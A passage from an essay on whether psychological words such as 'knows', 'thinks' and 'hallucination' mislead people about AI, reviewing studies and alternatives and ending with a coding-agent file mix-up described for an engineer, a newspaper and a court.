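None of these studies asked the writers whether they meant their words literally, and the sentences alone often don't show it. In June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) criticises the article for saying that the AI "was able to change Lemoine's mind" about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because this implies that LaMDA did so deliberately, though the paper grants that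 the weather can change someone's mind too. Lemoine might have used the sentence to describe a persuasive partner in an argument, while a reporter might have meant only that Lemoine thought differently after reading the program's output.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations, and a majority thought it at least possible. Freire and colleagues report that people who used such systems more were more willing to say so. Philosophers are far more sceptical. In a 2020 survey, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

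But someone who allows a small chance that ChatGPT has feelings hasn't said that it does, and may never have thought about the question before. The survey is also mainly about experience, and someone who is sure that ChatGPT feels nothing may also be sure that it knows the capital of France.

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan think speakers often can't tell whether they mean "knows" literally, so asking them might not help. A better study would ask what else they would say about the AI. For example, if a man says that a chatbot thinks his flight is on Tuesday, researchers could ask him why it thinks that, whether it might be wrong, and whether it still thinks that after he has closed the app. His answers would show which of the usual implications of "thinks" he relies on, whether or not he calls his use of the word literal.

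### Does the wording change what readers think?

Critics of psychological language usually assume that it gives readers a false idea of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 718 readers in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Each reader was given seven or eight pages of articles, either about language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each set of articles had two versions, with the same content in different words. For example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

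Before and after reading, the participants answered questions about AI, such as whether it would be as good as human doctors in 10 to 20 years and how far testing could make it safe. They also ranked who was most responsible when AI did harm. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot told a customer the wrong opening hours, and the participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses that the wording has an effect and that it has none. With both topics combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility, and were inconclusive on whether AI would equal human teachers. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on only seven measures. They gave weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers and were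 inconclusive on the other five measures, including the AI system's own responsibility.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they had a much more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So one session of reading can change people's opinions, but in this study the articles' content mattered more than their verbs.

Hou and colleagues point out that a single session can't show what years of such language might do. Their rewriting also changed more than the psychological words. Recommendation systems are "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other, so the experiment tested a style of writing more than the word "thinks". Still, an earlier experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) also found no overall effect of such language, in that case on how much people trusted an AI system.

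People's trust may depend more on what they think a chatbot can do. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that Freire and colleagues describe, participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. This is a correlation, and participants may have credited ChatGPT with knowledge because they had found its advice good. If wording does affect reliance, saying "It knows" is probably riskier than saying "It's sad tonight".

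Some people rely on AI too much. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants problems in which the obvious answer is wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant. When the assistant gave bad advice, participants did worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting it also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like language caused these effects. Lin mentions other research in which human-like features of the chatbot itself changed how users judged its accuracy and risks. A chatbot that tells its user "I'm certain" may do more harm than a journalist who writes that the chatbot "thinks".

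### Wishful names and borrowed words

Researchers can also mislead themselves with the words they choose. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott suggested that the programmer call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anybody that G0034 understands something.

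The engineer's remark passes this test. If she renamed her agent G0034, her colleague could still read the log and say, "G0034 thinks the file's gone." McDermott's warning applies better to a company that labels a button "Deep understanding" before anyone has tested what it does.

Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* extends McDermott's complaint to "think", "recognize", "reasoning" and "ignore". It objects to "ignore" because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything, which is a good observation about the word's grammar. But the article calls such language "anthropomorphizing and thus misleading", and Hou and colleagues give us reason to doubt that language misleads just because it anthropomorphizes. Whether "ignore" misleads depends on the case, as it did with the code freeze.

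Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre (2024) describe how AI researchers borrowed words from psychology, such as "learn", while brain scientists borrowed words from computing and began to write about how the brain processes and stores information. They think that, as a result, we now describe computers as if they had minds and brains as if they were computers. Someone who reads that a program remembers and that the brain retrieves stored data may think scientists have discovered a likeness, when the two fields have partly just swapped vocabularies. Floridi and Nobre are optimistic because technical terms tend to lose their misleading associations as knowledge grows.

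More direct proposals include a 2023 editorial in Nature Reviews Physics, which recommended editing papers to remove human-like descriptions of AI. Cheng and colleagues want reviewers to look out for such descriptions, and suggest writing that a model's performance on a task is poor, not that the model "struggles". They also point out that researchers who avoid this language in their papers still have to use it with their models, for instance when they tell a model to think step by step. Freire and colleagues accept psychological terms as shorthand, provided that the writer makes clear how far the comparison with people goes and doesn't treat good performance as proof of the capacities behind it.

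### Are the substitutes better?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell would replace "The AI system knows the answer" with a statement that the system's output contains the answer. Her wording is safer when a system has answered only once. But a reply that offers Madrid, Barcelona and Seville as equally likely also contains the capital of Spain. Knowing involves being able to pick out the right answer and give it again when the question is reworded. If researchers have tested a system for this ability and it passed, Mitchell's wording leaves out what they found.

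"Factual associations" can be more exact than "knowledge". "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes altering a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An association can run in only one direction, as it did in that model from the tower to the city, and "knows" would have hidden this. "Encodes" is similarly useful for information that researchers can extract from a network, although brain scientists borrowed the word from computing, so it is not as neutral as it sounds.

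Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues want to call a model's written steps "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning", because they worry that the usual name makes even experts overrate the models. But every multiplication inside the network is also an intermediate computation. The term "written steps" would distinguish the text from the rest of the processing and leave open whether the model needs the text to reach its answer. That seems to vary with the difficulty of the question.

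Freire and colleagues also collect alternatives to "hallucination". Critics dislike the word because a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something, while a model can invent a book title without perceiving anything. Some prefer "confabulation", but doctors use that word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false stories, so it too comes from human psychology. Others prefer "bullshit", meaning talk that shows no concern for the truth, but a speaker who doesn't care about truth also has a kind of attitude. "AI mirage" puts the illusion in the user, which is an improvement if the user was taken in, but an odd description of a false citation she spotted at once. "It made up a source" is clearer than any of these, even though "made up" ordinarily describes something people do.

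A writer can also keep the word and mark it, as in "understanding\*" or "AI-understanding". Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) mention both options in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, but use the plain word. They stipulate that language models understand their words in some sense, and ask what that consists in. They sorted the lists of numbers with which RoBERTa represents its vocabulary into 200 groups, and many groups contained words with related meanings, such as "shirt" and "shoes". This supports their claim that the model stores information about meaning word by word. However, a reader who skips the first page may take their statement that language models "succeed in understanding" to mean far more than they intend.

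A star might have prevented that mistake, but the reader still wouldn't have known how the new sense differs from the old one. Scare quotes have the same fault, as does the term "quasi-belief" unless the writer defines it. If the engineer says that her agent "thinks" the file has gone and draws quotation marks in the air, her colleague learns that she has reservations, but not whether she doubts that the agent will act on the supposed belief, will remember a correction, or minds being wrong. She could say which in one more sentence and leave out the quotation marks.

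### The case against avoiding the words

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, agree that researchers should choose their words carefully, but argue that much of the opposition to human-like descriptions rests on two misconceptions. The first is that a system trained for a simple purpose must work in a simple way. They reply that evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The second is that anything either thinks as humans do or doesn't think at all, so that one revealing failure is enough to show that it doesn't think.

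Psychologists use a story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" to test whether a listener realises that she will expect chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 sometimes still answered that she would expect chocolate. He concluded that such models probably can't follow what other people believe. Researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when the story said explicitly that she could see the contents. The errors may therefore have come partly from a failure to grasp that people can see into a transparent bag.

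This is a good reason to report failures exactly, and not to conclude from a single failure that "believes" or "understands" can never apply. It is a weaker objection to the editorial, because an editor may accept that machines could understand things and still delete "understands" from a paper whose experiment doesn't show it. Keller and Eisenmann also don't argue that the substitutes are worse, although some clearly are. Each of the engineer's replacements for "thinks" left out something her colleague needed, and some were much longer.

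Language that plays down what a system can do may also mislead people. Lin's example is "just autocomplete", which correctly describes how developers first train a model. But someone who applies it to a whole agent may overlook what the agent can do with its tools. A manager who hears that the agent only completes text may see no harm in giving it permission to delete the backups. Comparing a language model to a library also understates what the model can do, because a library doesn't combine its books into a new one. Lin recommends listing the tools and settings a system had when describing what it can do, which would help the manager more than either comparison.

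### One sentence for three audiences

At her desk, the engineer has no reason to stop saying "It thinks the file has been deleted." Her colleague knows what kind of thing the agent is, and the sentence tells him quickly what it will do and how to stop it. In the bug report that she writes later, she could put it differently:

> After listing one folder, the agent treated report.csv as deleted and began to rebuild it. It did not search the rest of the project.

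This version shows whoever fixes the agent what went wrong. But it is longer, and she would need to attach the log, because "treated as deleted" would also be true of an agent taking part in a recovery drill.

Now suppose that nobody stops the agent. It rebuilds report.csv from an old backup, and the warehouse uses the old figures and sends out the wrong orders. A newspaper might report:

> A company sent customers the wrong goods after an AI program failed to find the stock list and replaced it with an old copy. An employee had moved the list to another folder, where the program did not look.

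Readers who have never heard of a coding agent can follow this, and they learn that a person moved the file. But they might imagine a random fault, like a printer jam. The agent actually drew a conclusion from evidence, and would have dropped it if someone had corrected it. The reporter could add that the program "wrongly concluded that someone had deleted the list". The experiment with the two sets of articles suggests that this phrase is unlikely to give readers a very different view of AI. "The AI panicked" would be worse, because nothing in the log supports it.

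If a customer sues, the words matter more. Freire and colleagues cite research by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found no such effect overall, but their participants read general articles and then judged unrelated cases, whereas a court hears a description of the system that did the damage. "The agent believed the file had been deleted" may also suggest that the agent was the one at fault. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia dealt with a similar suggestion when Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a discounted fare. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable. A statement for the court might therefore read:

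> The company gave the agent permission to create and replace files without asking. At 10.42 the agent listed the contents of one folder. The list did not include report.csv, which an employee had moved at 9.15. The agent wrote that the file seemed to have been deleted, and at 10.44 it created a new file with that name from a March backup.

The court can check each of these sentences against a record and see which decisions people made. But the statement doesn't explain why the agent created the new file, so a lawyer will probably ask. The engineer can answer, "Because it thought the old one had been deleted." If the lawyer asks what she means by "thought", she can point to the folder listing, to what the agent wrote, and to earlier occasions when it stopped rebuilding a file as soon as someone told it where the original was.
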